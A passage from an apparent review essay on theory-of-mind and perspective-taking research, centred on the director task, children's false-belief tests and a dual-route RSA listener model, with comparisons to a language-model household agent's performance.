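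A listener can also learn what is in a place they cannot see by reasoning about what the director sees and wants. If the director wants a tie but cannot see the one the listener sees, there must be another tie that the director can see.

People do reason this way. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017), participants watched an animated figure look for lunch among three food carts. They couldn't see which cart was where, but they knew the figure's order of preference and that its favourite and second favourite might be closed. In one scene the figure saw the north cart, walked on until it could see the west cart, and then went back north. Participants concluded that the second favourite was in the north and that the favourite was in the west but closed. The figure would have stayed in the north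 if its favourite had been open there, and it would have carried on to the east if it had not yet found its favourite.

Baker and colleagues compared 114 such judgements with the predictions of several computer models. A model that inferred the figure's beliefs, desires and perceptions from its movements had a correlation of 0.91 with people's answers, compared with 0.61 for a model that used only the direction of movement. Although the question was about the position of the carts, people's answers were hard to explain without some reasoning about the figure's mind.

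In *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024) asked a panel of experts to agree on a common vocabulary. Ninety percent accepted a definition of "mentalizing" as the ability to attribute mental states, including knowledge and perception, to oneself and others, and most had been using the word as a synonym for theory of mind. By this definition, working out that the director can see into a closed-off compartment counts as mentalizing, and so does working out that the director cannot see the blue tie. Hidden-content reasoning and filtering would therefore both qualify, so definitions alone won't separate them.

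Quesque and colleagues recommend using "theory of mind" more narrowly, to mean thinking about mental states with the help of everyday psychological knowledge, such as the knowledge that people's mental states differ. The inference about the missing tie fits that definition, but a search for any unseen tie does not.

The household scenes can't show whether a listener reasons about what the director sees or merely looks elsewhere. The home has only three locations, so in a scene with a director-only area, only one location is hidden from the listener, and the director can see it. The listener will go there either way. A home with two locations hidden from the listener, only one of them visible to the director, would separate the two explanations. A listener who reasoned from the request would go to the location the director could see, while one who was only searching would have no reason to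 prefer it.

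## How children and adults handle what a partner cannot see or does not know

Annese and colleagues say that their household agent reproduces a pattern that Keysar, Lin and Barr found in adults in *Limits on theory of mind use in adults* (2003). If they are right, the agent's failures are common in people too and not peculiar to language models. Whether they are right depends on whether human listeners struggle to ignore what the director cannot see or to imagine what only the director can see. Most research on children and adults has tested only whether they can ignore something that their partner does not see or know.

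### What children understand, and when

Children can judge whether someone sees an object before they can judge how it looks to that person, as Flavell, Everett and colleagues reported in 1981. In the best-known test, a picture of a turtle lies flat on a table between a child and an adult. Three-year-olds can usually say whether the adult sees the turtle, but often can't say that it looks upside down from the adult's side.

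The age at which children account for a partner's view depends on how researchers test it. In two experiments by Laha and Woo with 148 children, three- and four-year-olds spontaneously turned pictures and books the right way up for a partner. Children struggle with harder tasks until much later. In *Picturing perspectives*, children aged four to eight were asked to choose the picture that showed how a layout looked to someone in a different position. When the layout had several objects, five-, six- and seven-year-olds chose their own view more often than eight-year-olds did.

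Children also understand that someone doesn't know a fact before they understand that someone believes something false. In 2004, Wellman and Liu arranged short tests for preschoolers into a scale that reflects this order. In the ignorance test, a child looks into a drawer, finds a toy dog, then says whether Polly, who has never looked inside, knows what is there. In a false-belief test, a child sees that a box of plasters holds a toy pig, then says what someone who has never opened the box will think is inside. Children who pass this false-belief test usually pass the ignorance test too, but many pass only the ignorance test.

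According to a timeline in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2012), children distinguish knowledge from ignorance at about two years old and understand that people can hold different beliefs at about four. Bloom and German's *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (2000) describes an experiment by O'Neill that fits the earlier age. Two-year-olds watched someone put an attractive toy on a high shelf while their parent was either present or away. When they later asked the parent for help, they were more likely to name the toy and gesture towards it if the parent had been away.

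Wimmer and Perner introduced the false-belief test in 1983 with a story about a boy called Maxi. His mother moves his chocolate while he is out, and children are asked where he will look for it. Those who fail usually say he will look where the chocolate really is. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith made a simpler version, the story of Sally and Anne, for children with autism. Wellman, Cross and Watson combined 178 studies of such tests in a 2001 meta-analysis. According to a summary of the evidence by Coburn, Bernstein and Begeer (2014), most children under four fail and most pass by six.

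A child may reach the correct answer through a simpler rule, which Fabricius, Gonzales and Pesch describe in *Perceptual access reasoning (PAR) in developing a representational theory of mind* (2021). The child may think that people who haven't seen where something is don't know where it is, and that people who don't know get it wrong. Maxi did not see the chocolate move, so the child expects him to look in the wrong place. If the story has only two places, the wrong one is where Maxi left the chocolate, so the child passes.

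Adding a third place, where the chocolate has never been, shows that children are using the rule. The child now has to choose between two places where the chocolate isn't, and will pick the right answer only about half the time. Such tests suggest that children don't reliably understand false beliefs until they are six or seven, according to an account of the research in Medical Xpress, *Children do not understand concept of others having false beliefs* (2021).

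Other psychologists put the ability much earlier. Scott and Baillargeon (2009) list several studies of infants aged 13 to 18 months. In one, 14.5-month-olds watched a woman who kept reaching for a doll with blue pigtails instead of a stuffed skunk. While she was away, the doll went into a plain box and the skunk into a box with a tuft of blue hair. Someone who had missed this would expect the doll in the box with the tuft. The infants looked longer when the woman reached for the plain box, which the researchers took as a sign of surprise.

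In a later review, Scott and Baillargeon argued that young children can represent false beliefs but fail the traditional tests because the tests demand too much processing. Apperly and Butterfill proposed instead that people have two systems for tracking beliefs. One develops early and is efficient but has strict limits, while the other develops later and takes more effort. Other laboratories have also had trouble repeating some of the infant results, so the age at which children first understand false beliefs remains in dispute.

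Bloom and German object that passing the false-belief test takes more than theory of mind, and that theory of mind involves more than the test measures. To pass, a child must follow two characters, remember two locations, and understand that the question is where Sally will look, not where she should look. Three-year-olds also fail similar tests that don't involve beliefs. In one, someone photographs a scene and then changes it, and the child has to say what the photograph shows. In another, a marble goes into a box, and a screen then hides the box and a basket beside it. In front of the screen, the experimenter moves a second marble from a copy of the box to a copy of the basket. Three-year-olds have trouble saying that the first marble is still in its box.

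The false-belief test doesn't measure all of theory of mind, because children who fail it still understand a good deal about other people. Before they are two, they can attribute goals to others, understand pretence, and follow a speaker's gaze to learn what a new word refers to. Bloom and German still think passing the test is informative, and say it would be big news if a two-year-old or a chimpanzee did so. The rule that Fabricius and colleagues describe makes passing less informative too, at least when the story has only two hiding places.

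In all these tests of ignorance and false belief, the child knows more than the other person. The child has seen inside Polly's drawer and has watched the chocolate move. The tests therefore don't show when children can work out what someone else sees when the child cannot see it. They give no reason to think that hidden-content reasoning develops later than filtering.

### Reaching for the hidden candle

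Adults have no trouble understanding that Polly, who has never looked inside a drawer, doesn't know what it contains, or that Maxi, who didn't see his chocolate being moved, will look for it where he left it. Yet Keysar and colleagues found in 2000 that adults following a director's instructions to move objects sometimes reached for a candle that they knew the director could not see.

Twenty adults took part as listeners in their first experiment. The director was a research assistant following a script, but the listeners believed the roles had been assigned at random. He had a photograph of the shelf with its objects rearranged, and he told the listener how to make the real shelf match it. The photograph showed the same slots blocked, so listeners could tell that only objects both people could see were part of the game. The two also swapped roles for one practice trial to make sure the listener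 understood the director's view. A small camera on a headband tracked the listener's eye.

Each listener worked through 12 arrangements. In six, a slot hidden from the director held a competitor, an object that fitted one of his instructions better than the object he meant. One competitor was the smallest candle, and another was the lowest block on the shelf when he asked for "the bottom block". In the other six, the same slot held something irrelevant, such as a toy monkey instead of the candle. People glance around a shelf anyway, so the difference in attention to the candle and the monkey shows how much attention the candle attracted by fitting the director's words.

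Keysar and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 40 more people to rule out the possibility that listeners had lost track of which objects were hidden. This time the hidden slots were the same in every arrangement, and the listeners put the objects into those slots themselves. The results hardly changed:

| Measure | Experiment 1: competitor | Experiment 1: irrelevant object | Experiment 2: competitor | Experiment 2: irrelevant object |
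|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of looks at the hidden object | 1.01 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Average time spent looking at it (milliseconds) | 420 | 178 | 452 | 106 |
| Median time to the last look at the right object before reaching (milliseconds) | 2,767 | 2,067 | 3,300 | 2,600 |
| Trials with a reach for the hidden object | 23% | None | 20% | One trial |

In both experiments, listeners on average looked at the competitor before the object the director meant, but they usually corrected themselves before reaching. In the first experiment, they reached for the competitor and then drew back in 6% of trials, and moved it in another 17%.

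The listeners did pay some attention to the director's view. In the second experiment, they looked at the shared objects more often than at the hidden ones during the five seconds before the critical instruction, but they searched among both once they heard it. Keysar and colleagues concluded that common ground either plays no part in a listener's first interpretation or only partly limits it, and that they could not tell which from their data. They suggested that starting from one's own view takes little effort and usually works, because speakers tend to fit their words to their listeners and can correct misunderstandings.

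### A candle inside a bag

A candle in plain sight might draw a listener's eye even if the listener knows it is irrelevant. In their 2003 experiments, Keysar, Lin and Barr therefore hid the competitor from both the listener and the director. Barr's review *Visual world studies of conversational perspective taking* describes the procedure. Listeners received a box of objects to hide from the director in the blocked slots. They put one of these objects in a bag first, so they knew what it was but could no longer see it.

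When the director's description fitted the object in the bag better than the one she meant, listeners often took her to mean the object in the bag, and some tried to move the bag. The error rate was again around 20%, so the errors did not depend on seeing the competing object.

In a second experiment, some listeners believed that the director was wrong about what the bag held. She might think it held a toy truck when it held a small candle. This should have made the difference between her knowledge and the listener's more obvious, but these listeners were no less egocentric than those who thought she didn't know what the bag held.

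This experiment requires less of the listener than the story of Sally and Anne, even though the director has a false belief. If she says "the small candle", she cannot mean the bag, whether she thinks it holds a truck or has no idea what is in it, so the listener only has to rule out the bag. A request for "the truck" would have tested reasoning about her false belief, because the listener would have had to realize that she might mean the bag. Both experiments therefore test filtering of an object that the listener remembers rather than sees.

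Keysar, Lin and Barr concluded that adults can tell their own beliefs from another person's when they reflect on them, but don't routinely use this ability to interpret what the person says or does. Later work fits the idea that the difficulty lies in using knowledge of another person's perspective. *Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric?* describes a study by Legg and colleagues in which listeners made about as many egocentric errors when the director's perspective was easy to work out as when it was harder. Rubio-Fernández questions whether the director task measures theory of mind, since selective attention may be enough to choose correctly.

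The error rate also varies between versions of the task. Barr reports that adults make egocentric errors in about 40–50% of the relevant trials in a computerised version without feedback.

### What changes with age

Children generally behave more egocentrically than adults when they judge another person's perspective. In *Perspective taking in children and adults* (2004), Epley, Morewedge and Keysar tracked the eye movements of both groups during a communication task. They argued that adults' initial interpretations are just as egocentric as children's, but that adults are better at correcting them.

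Surtees and Apperly tested 136 adults and children aged six to ten in *Egocentrism and Automatic Perspective Taking in Children and Adults*. Participants heard a statement about how many dots they or a figure on the screen could see, and judged whether it was correct. Overall performance improved with age. But participants of all ages found it harder to judge the figure's view when it differed from their own, and this difficulty did not decrease with age.

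The participants also found it harder to judge their own view when the figure saw something different. They seem to have processed the figure's view even when they didn't need to, which would be unexpected if people considered other perspectives only to correct a mistake.

Dumontheil, Apperly and Blakemore reported in 2010 that performance on the director task continues to improve through adolescence, based on a study of girls and women aged about 7 to 27. Participants saw pictures of a 4 × 4 set of shelves holding eight objects and heard instructions from a director who stood behind the shelves, a procedure identical to the one described in *Personality traits and theory of mind*. Adults did better than adolescents of 14 to 17 when they had to consider the director's view, but those adolescents did as well as adults when they followed an arbitrary rule instead.

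Symeonidou, Ferguson and colleagues (2020) tracked participants' eye movements and found that adolescents were slower than adults to infer complex social intentions but not basic false beliefs. The late improvement in the director task therefore fits better with teenagers learning to use what they already understand, and is unlikely to mean that they are still learning what a false belief is.

### Do listeners begin with their own view?

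The experiments from 2000 and 2003 don't show that listeners start out ignoring the director's view, because they compared a hidden candle only with a hidden monkey. To show this, they would also have needed to compare the hidden candle with an equally suitable one that both people could see. If listeners began with their own view alone, the two candles would attract them equally. Barr, who had helped to run the experiments, later accepted this criticism.

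Keysar proposed a strict standard for research on common ground in *Unconfounding Common Ground* (1997). The listener also individually knows everything in common ground. A listener who uses shared information may therefore be using it only because it is available, without considering whether the other person has it. To show that common ground matters, an experimenter must keep the information the same and change only whether it is shared.

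In 2003, Hanna, Tanenhaus and Trueswell compared how listeners treat objects their partner also knows about with how they treat objects only they know about. A director and a listener sat on opposite sides of a divider and established in conversation which coloured shapes they both had. The director then asked for a red triangle. The listener had a second red triangle, which was shared in some trials and known only to the listener in others. From the earliest moments, listeners looked more at the shared target than at a second triangle that only they knew about. Nadig and Sedivy had reported a similar result in 2002 with children of five and six.

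Heller, Grodner and Tanenhaus found in 2008 that common ground can guide listeners before they have heard which object the director wants. For example, a shelf might hold a big duck, a small duck, a big box and a small box, with the small box hidden from the director. Directors need to mention size to pick out one of the ducks, but not to pick out the only box they can see. Listeners who heard "the big" began to look at the big duck before they heard "duck".

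Barr agrees that these results rule out a purely egocentric first stage, but he doubts that listeners use common ground to interpret the director's words. Before the director speaks, listeners know which objects are shared and may already be looking at them. That early preference could continue after the director starts talking.

He tested this with words that begin with the same sounds. Listeners heard an instruction to click on a bucket while the screen also showed a buckle, which they believed the speaker either could or could not see. Just as the word began, before it could affect their gaze, the probability that listeners were looking at this object was about 0.20 when they believed the speaker could see it and about 0.05 when they believed the speaker could not.

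A listener who combined these expectations with the sounds should be much less tempted by a buckle that the speaker can't see. Let *p* be the probability that the listener gives to the buckle before the speaker names anything, with the rest divided equally among the bucket and two other objects. After the first few sounds, which fit "bucket" and "buckle" equally well, the probability of the buckle should be

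*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)/3).

Barr found that, compared with an object whose name sounded different, the buckle distracted listeners from the bucket about as much when they believed the speaker couldn't see it as when they believed it was shared. If the two gaze figures stand in for the listener's expectations, the result should have fallen from about 43% for a shared buckle to 14% for one the speaker cannot see.

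A verb did have the expected effect. The buckle's similar name mattered less when the instruction was to "empty the bucket", because a buckle cannot be emptied. Barr therefore suggests that people use common ground to anticipate what a speaker will mention but fail to combine it with word recognition.

Brown-Schmidt and Hanna objected that Barr's listeners heard recordings and never built up common ground with a live partner. Barr replied that the structure of the game already made clear what was shared, just as people at dinner ask for the salt without first checking that the other person can see it. His listeners also looked at shared objects far more than at hidden ones before the word began, so they had noticed the difference.

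The way the director speaks may also account for some of the errors. Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman repeated the 2003 task online in *The division of labor in communication* (2018) and got closely matching results, with slightly more errors. They suspect that some participants did not understand how the virtual curtains blocked the director's view. They mainly argue that the scripted directors were uncooperative. A director who knows she cannot see into some slots also knows that the listener may see other objects there, and a considerate director would add a detail to avoid confusion.

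Hawkins and Goodman made the same argument in an earlier paper, *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use*. They found that scripted directors gave less informative instructions than directors who chose their own words. On this view, listeners expect the director to help avoid ambiguity. When she says "the small candle" and one candle is clearly the smallest, the listener can reasonably suppose that her words are precise enough. This expectation makes choosing that candle more understandable, but it is still a mistake because the listener knows she can't see it.

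### Comparing the adults with the household agent

The adults in the 2003 experiments failed at filtering, which Annese and colleagues say their agent does perfectly. The listeners took objects that the director didn't know about even though the right object was in view. They had no reason to imagine something that only the director could see, so the experiments did not test whether adults find this difficult. If the agent really does filter perfectly, it differs from these adults on filtering, but the 2003 results include no human figure to compare with its reported failures at reasoning about what only a partner can see.

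It is also unclear whether the agent filters better than people do. In the first experiment from 2000, adults moved the hidden object in 17% of the trials with a competitor. The agent chose correctly in all five runs, but every run used the same arrangement, and an agent with an error rate above 17% could still get five out of five.

The agent also had an easier choice than people did in the experiments by Keysar and colleagues, where the hidden object fitted the director's words better than the right one did. In the household's Perspective Taking scene, both objects fit the request. Wu and Keysar gave people a choice of this kind in 2007. According to Barr, 65% of the listeners asked which object the director meant at least once, although only one of the candidates was in common ground. Asian participants did not show this pattern. The agent never asked in the Perspective Taking scene.

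The agent's behavior most resembled the adults' errors in the household scene Distractor, where it usually took a tie that the director couldn't see. But the adults passed over a correct object they could see, while the agent would have had to search for one or ask.

Keysar, Lin and Barr described a gap between what adults know about another person's view and what they do with that knowledge, and the agent may still have a loosely similar gap. Their listeners had hidden the objects themselves, so they knew what the director could not see. Annese and colleagues report no such check on their agent. They could have asked it to list the objects in the director's view before it chose. If it left the tie off the list and then took it anyway, it would be making the adults' mistake. If it listed the tie, it would have misunderstood the scene. *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language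 Models Choose* (2026) reports that, in versions of the task with images, asking this kind of question can also change which object a model chooses.

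## Perfect scores by attention alone: what the director task measures

A listener can choose correctly every time in the director task without thinking about the director. Someone who learns at the start which slots the director cannot see can stop looking at them and choose among the rest. Rubio-Fernández (2016) found in *The director task* that some people report doing this. She also argued that people who keep looking at the hidden object may be thinking more about the director.

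The claim that the household agent takes the director's perspective is based on the same kind of score. Annese and colleagues say filtering relies mainly on selective attention, but their conclusion calls the agent's performance flawless Level 1 perspective-taking. These are different claims, because a listener can ignore a slot without judging what anyone sees.

### The fish in the grey cell

Rubio-Fernández recruited 42 students at University College London in pairs, with one student as the director and the other as the listener. They sat across from each other at two computers, each showing a 2 × 2 grid. The listener's grid held four pictures, one of them on a grey background. The experimenter explained that the grey cell was empty on the director's screen and that only the director could see which picture was the target. The pictures were in different positions on the two screens, so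 the director had to describe the target instead of saying "top left".

For the first 16 trials, the game worked as the experimenter had described. In seven of them, the listener saw two identical pictures, one on grey and one on white, and had to ignore the grey one. Six others showed two similar pictures on white, which got listeners used to hearing a colour or size.

In seven critical trials in the second half, Rubio-Fernández moved the grey cell on the director's screen without either student knowing. The listener might see an orange fish on white and a blue fish on grey, but the director could see both fish and so asked for "the orange fish".

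The orange fish was still the right answer. But a listener thinking about the director had a reason to wonder why she mentioned the colour if she could see only one fish. The clue was weak, because people often mention a colour when they don't need to.

Every listener clicked on the right picture every time, which Rubio-Fernández expected with such small grids. Listeners differed in their answers to a questionnaire afterwards, which first asked whether anything was peculiar about the director's instructions, and later whether they had suspected that the director could see into the grey cell. Four of the 21 listeners had noticed nothing peculiar and said they had tried to block out the grey cell. The other 17 had noticed that the director gave more detail than necessary. One of them thought she was just being helpful, but the remaining 16 suspected that she could sometimes see the grey cell's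 contents, and all 16 could describe at least one example.

The four who blocked out the grey cell were ideal perspective-takers by the usual scoring, because the hidden picture never misled them. But blocking out the cell made it hard for them to notice that the director knew more than she should. They got perfect scores through attention, and people who were tracking what the director knew got the same scores.

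Rubio-Fernández reports that 16 out of 21 is significantly above chance. But the test compares the result with 50%, and there is no reason to expect half of all listeners to become suspicious by chance. Her argument doesn't depend on this comparison, since it requires only some listeners of each kind.

### What a look at the hidden object means

Rubio-Fernández also tracked the listeners' eyes. She predicted that suspicious listeners' looks at the grey cell would fall in the first half of the experiment, as they got used to the game, and rise in the second, as they began to suspect something. In both the seven early trials with identical pictures and the seven critical trials, she compared the first three with the last three. Both the predicted fall and the predicted rise were statistically significant among the 16 suspicious listeners.

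In earlier versions of the task, such as those by Keysar and colleagues, a look at a hidden object counted as a sign of egocentrism. But these listeners looked at the hidden fish more while working out what the director knew. A look at a hidden object is therefore ambiguous, because the listener may have forgotten the director's view or may be thinking about it.

Whether suspicion caused the rise is less clear. Only five listeners were not suspicious, too few for a statistical test, and Rubio-Fernández judged by eye that their looks did not follow a U shape. But in her figures for these five, the average share of looks that went to the grey cell rose from about 7% in the first three critical trials to about 18% in the last three, with increases for four of the five. Something other than suspicion, such as boredom with an easy game, may therefore explain part of the rise among the 16 suspicious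 listeners.

The questionnaire is better evidence, although asking listeners directly whether the director could see the grey cell may have first raised the suspicion for some of them. But that wouldn't easily explain how they remembered particular trials in which the director's words had seemed odd.

Rubio-Fernández also objects that the standard task asks people to give up their normal assumption that others know and talk about more than they can currently see. She gives the example of a stranger on a train who remarks that today is as windy as the day you were born. You would wonder how the stranger knew when you were born. In the director task, listeners have to assume that the director knows only about the objects in view. When they consider a hidden candle, they may be treating the director as a normal person who could know about it.

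The household experiment is meant to settle this by telling the agent that the director knows only what he sees. That makes the right choice clearer, but it also gives the agent a rule about the director's knowledge that the agent would otherwise have to work out.

### A rule is easier than a director

If the director task only required ignoring certain slots, the reason for ignoring them shouldn't affect the listener's accuracy. Apperly, Carroll and colleagues (2010), in *Why are there limits on theory of mind use?*, tested this by comparing a director with an arbitrary rule. One group had to click on objects that the director could see, and the other on objects that were not in front of an opaque barrier. The right answers were the same for both groups, but the group with a director made more errors.

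In two other experiments, Apperly and colleagues found that having to switch between perspectives did not make these errors more frequent. They concluded that adults switch perspectives efficiently but are relatively inefficient at using what another person knows to interpret what that person says.

In *Error rate on the director's task* (2017), Legg, Olivier and colleagues repeated the comparison online and added a harder kind of perspective-taking. They showed people a picture of shelves with 16 slots and eight objects. In the first version, opaque barriers hid some objects from the director. In the second, the barriers were transparent but red, so a blue mug behind one looked purple to him. If he asked for the largest blue mug, he could not mean that one. In the third version, people followed a rule instead of a director.

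Each person responded to 32 critical instructions. In the 16 that served as a comparison, the object behind the barrier could not be mistaken for the right one, and no one chose it. In the other 16, it fitted the request. In eight of these, such as a request for the largest blue mug, it was a better match than the right object, and in the other eight it was an equally good match. The table shows how often people chose it when it fitted.

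| Version | People included | Barrier object matched better | Barrier object matched equally well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director, opaque barriers | 30 | 21.3% | 10.4% |
| Director, red barriers | 25 | 16.5% | 3.5% |
| Rule, red barriers | 24 | 4.7% | 1.6% |

When the object behind the barrier matched the instruction better, both groups with a director made significantly more errors than the group with a rule. The fairest comparison is between the two versions with red barriers, because the barriers can't explain the difference.

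The average error rate of 4.7% understates how easy the rule was. With 24 people each given eight such instructions, that rate means nine errors in all. The large spread that Legg and colleagues report fits only if one person made eight of them, another made one, and the other 22 made none.

Having a director therefore makes the task harder, but it isn't obvious why. Listeners might misjudge what the director sees. They might judge it correctly but find it harder to remember or use than a rule. Or working it out might take effort they need for the rest of the task. Legg and colleagues reasoned that if misjudgements caused the difficulty, errors should increase when the perspective was more complex. People made no more errors with the red barriers than with the opaque ones, which counts against that explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the red barriers may also have been easier to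 notice.

In the household scene Perspective Taking, the candidate objects fit the request equally well. Legg and colleagues suggest that such cases may be a less sensitive test of egocentrism, because the listener doesn't have to reject the object that seems to fit best.

Researchers could repeat the comparison with an agent by describing the same scene in two ways. One version would say that the director cannot see the shelf, and the other would forbid the agent to take anything from the shelf. A higher score on the second version would suggest that the agent, like the adults, finds it harder to account for a director's view than to follow a rule. Equal scores would be hard to interpret, since the agent might turn the director's blocked view into a rule before choosing.

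### A camera in place of the director

The extra difficulty a director adds might not come from reasoning about minds. In *Mentalizing or submentalizing in a communication task?*, Santiesteban, Shah and colleagues (2014) replaced the director on the far side of the shelves with a camera, and people performed the same. Autistic adults did as well as a matched comparison group with either the director or the camera.

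Santiesteban and colleagues took these results as evidence for submentalizing. *Submentalizing* (Heyes, 2014) introduced the term for general mental processes that produce behaviour resembling reasoning about other minds. One such process is object-centred spatial coding, which registers where something is relative to an object. In an experiment that Heyes describes, people saw a picture of Marilyn Monroe's face or of a Volkswagen Beetle tilted on its side, with a target above or below the centre. They responded faster when the required response matched the target's position on the face's own left or right. The car, which has a left and a right but no point of view, produced the same effect.

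In the director task, a listener could register which slots are open on the far side of the shelves without thinking that anyone sees into them. This would also explain why following a rule is easier. Rubio-Fernández reports that Santiesteban and colleagues argued that the rule used by Apperly and colleagues didn't require people to work out positions relative to something else.

The autism result fits this account if autistic adults have difficulty with reasoning about minds but not with spatial coding. But some autistic adults do well on explicit tests of theory of mind, as Heyes notes when discussing another experiment. They might solve the director task by deliberately thinking about what the director sees, so their good performance doesn't show that the task can be done without theory of mind.

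A more obvious problem with the camera result is that cameras record what is in front of them, so people may have thought about what the camera could "see" just as they thought about what the director could see. Santiesteban and colleagues argued against this interpretation. Rubio-Fernández raised the opposite objection, that the director in their study had no more of a mind than the camera. He was a picture of a person with recorded instructions, so people would have had to pretend he had a mind. She compares this to judging a tennis player's ability by having her play against a wall. The criticism also applies to the studies by Apperly and colleagues and by Legg and colleagues, whose directors were pictures too.

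Her own experiment used two real people, and she argues that submentalizing cannot explain the suspicious listeners. A listener who registers only which cells are open or closed could not wonder whether the director knows something she shouldn't. Her results still fit part of Heyes's account, because the four listeners who blocked out the grey cell did well without tracking what the director knew. She disputes Santiesteban and colleagues' broader conclusion that adults rarely think about other people's mental states, in experiments or in everyday life.

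Heyes's review discusses five other experimental tasks, including the dot task, but not the director task. Surtees and Apperly used the dot task to show that a figure's different view interferes even when people only have to count the dots they see themselves. Heyes cites experiments in which an arrow slowed people about as much as a figure did, which suggests that the direction the figure faces matters more than any mind people attribute to it. But Surtees and Apperly found no such effect when they replaced the figure with an object that only pointed.

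A third possibility is that the standard dot task is demanding, because people have to remember a number and a perspective, compare them with the picture, and switch perspectives from one trial to the next. *Visual perspective taking is not automatic in a simplified Dot task* (Rubio-Fernandez, Long and colleagues, 2022) removed these demands. Participants first spent 40 trials reporting how many dots they saw themselves, and only then reported how many a man in the picture could see. In the first part, his different view no longer interfered with the answers of the 90 schoolchildren or the 30 adults. The earlier effect may therefore have come from limits on memory and control rather than from mind-reading or the pull of a pointing figure.

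Heyes proposes a better control for such experiments. People would first try on two visors of different colours and find that they can see through only one. They would then do the task with a figure wearing one of the visors. The figure faces the same way with either visor, so if it affects them only when it wears the transparent one, they must be using what they know about seeing. The director could wear the visors in the director task, and listeners who relied only on the positions of the barriers would make the same choices whichever visor the director wore.

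*Trial, Task, And Trait of Theory of Mind* (Hao, 2026) raises the problem that a task may reliably show that a change of instructions affects average performance, yet be poor at telling people with strong theory of mind from those with weak. In Rubio-Fernández's experiment, accuracy did not distinguish the suspicious listeners from the others. Ranking language models by accuracy on such a task would have the same problem.

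### A model of a listener with two strategies

Seghi, Friedrich and colleagues at the University of Tübingen express the difference between the two kinds of listener mathematically in *A Dual-Route RSA Model of Pragmatic Inference*. They use the rational speech act (RSA) framework, in which listeners work backwards from what a sensible speaker would have said. Their model listener can either filter out hidden objects or reason about what the speaker sees.

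Let *w* be an object, *u* the speaker's words and *b* the speaker's blind spot, the cell she cannot see. The filtering listener takes the blind spot as given and looks for an object in common ground that fits the words:

*F*(*w* | *u*, *b*) ∝ fit(*u*, *w*) × *P*(*w*).

fit(*u*, *w*) is 1 if the words *u* are true of the object *w* and *w* is in common ground, and 0 otherwise. *P*(*w*) is the probability that *w* was the target before the speaker said anything. ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results have to be scaled to add up to 1.

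The other listener doesn't take the blind spot as given. This listener imagines a cooperative speaker who chooses her words according to

*S*(*u* | *w*, *b*) ∝ exp(*α*[log *F*(*w* | *u*, *b*) − cost(*u*)]).

The speaker prefers words that would lead a filtering listener to the right object, and avoids words that take more effort. The number *α* sets how strongly she favours the best choice. The listener then works backwards from her words to the object and the blind spot together:

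*T*(*w*, *b* | *u*) ∝ *S*(*u* | *w*, *b*) × *P*(*w*, *b*).

Adding up the probabilities for all possible blind spots gives *T*(*w* | *u*), the chance that each object is the target. Seghi and colleagues combine the two strategies with a weight *ρ* between 0 and 1:

*L*(*w* | *u*) = (1 − *ρ*) × *F*(*w* | *u*, *b*) + *ρ* × *T*(*w* | *u*).

The listener only filters at *ρ* = 0 and always reasons about the speaker at *ρ* = 1. The weight *ρ* depends on a general baseline, the individual and the kind of training the listener has had.

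### Seven orange fish

A small example shows how the two strategies can differ without affecting the listener's choice. Suppose a listener sees an orange fish, a blue fish and a shoe. The listener thinks there is a 90% chance that the blue fish is hidden from the director and a 10% chance that the shoe is hidden instead, in which case the director sees both fish. The target is the orange fish, and the director can say "the fish" or "the orange fish". With no penalty on either phrase and *α* = 1, the director chooses each phrase in proportion to how well it would guide a filtering listener.

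| What the director sees | "The fish" leads to the orange fish | "The orange fish" leads to the orange fish | Chance that she says "the orange fish" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The orange fish and the shoe | Always | Always | 1/2 |
| Both fish | Half the time | Always | 2/3 |

The director is more likely to mention the colour if she sees both fish. After hearing "the orange fish" once, a listener who reasons about the speaker should therefore raise the 10% chance that she sees the blue fish to

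(0.10 × 2/3) / (0.10 × 2/3 + 0.90 × 1/2) ≈ 0.13, or 13%.

Each further "orange fish" multiplies the odds by 4/3. The odds start at 1 to 9, so after seven such requests they are

1/9 × (4/3)⁷ ≈ 0.83,

which corresponds to a probability of about 45%. The listener has gone from near certainty that the blue fish is hidden to thinking it almost as likely that the director can see it.

The filtering listener never updates, because the formula for *F* takes the blind spot as given. Both listeners nevertheless choose the orange fish all seven times. In the combined formula, *F* and *T* both give the orange fish a probability of 1, so *L* is also 1 whatever the value of *ρ*. We therefore can't tell from a perfect score how much a listener reasons about the speaker.

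The example simplifies the task. It assumes that the director either sees the supposedly hidden fish in all seven trials or in none, and that the listener carries the conclusion from one trial to the next, which the formulas of Seghi and colleagues don't specify. It also assumes that, before the director speaks, the listener considers each object she can see equally likely to be the target. Real directors have more than two phrases to choose from. In Rubio-Fernández's experiment, some said "the puppy" where others said "the brown dog".

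The 10% starting point is arbitrary, and the speaker with *α* = 1 is not very careful, because she says "the fish" a third of the time when she can see two. The colour-word rates that Jara-Ettinger and Rubio-Fernandez used imply a more careful speaker, who mentions a necessary colour about 94.5% of the time and an unnecessary one about 55% of the time. With those rates, the probability after seven requests would be about 83%, but only about 31% if the listener had started at 1%. The model can therefore explain why many listeners became suspicious, but it doesn't predict that 16 of 21 would.

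Seghi and colleagues plan two experiments to measure the difference that accuracy scores don't capture. Each has 25 training trials and 20 test trials. In one experiment, the training grids mark the director's blind spot in grey. In the other, listeners have to infer it from her requests over five trials. In the test phase, all listeners see a cell marked in grey, and two out of every five trials use Rubio-Fernández's secret change. Seghi and colleagues predict that listeners who had to infer the blind spot in training will respond more slowly to the changed trials and report more suspicion. Their abstract gives no results.

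Such a result would have more than one explanation. Training without grey cells may encourage people to think about what the director sees, as Seghi and colleagues suppose, but it also teaches them that her choice of words is a clue to what she cannot see. They might keep using that clue in the test out of habit.

Both strategies in the model are also far from hidden-content reasoning. In the household scene Distractor, the only tie the listener sees is hidden from the director, so nothing in common ground fits the request. The filtering formula gives every object a value of 0, and these values can't be scaled up to 1. A listener using the second strategy can reconsider the blind spot and decide that the director must see this tie after all. To conclude that she means a different tie, the listener would have to include objects it has never seen among the possible values of *w*. The experiments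 don't require this, because their listeners can see every object in the grid.

Rubio-Fernández's trick could test whether a language-model agent does more than filter out what the director cannot see. In the scene description, the blue tie would be hidden from the director, but she would keep asking for "the red tie". If the agent asked how she knew about the blue one, or took her later requests less literally, it would be using her words to revise its beliefs about what she sees. An agent that kept taking the red tie without comment would also get a perfect score.

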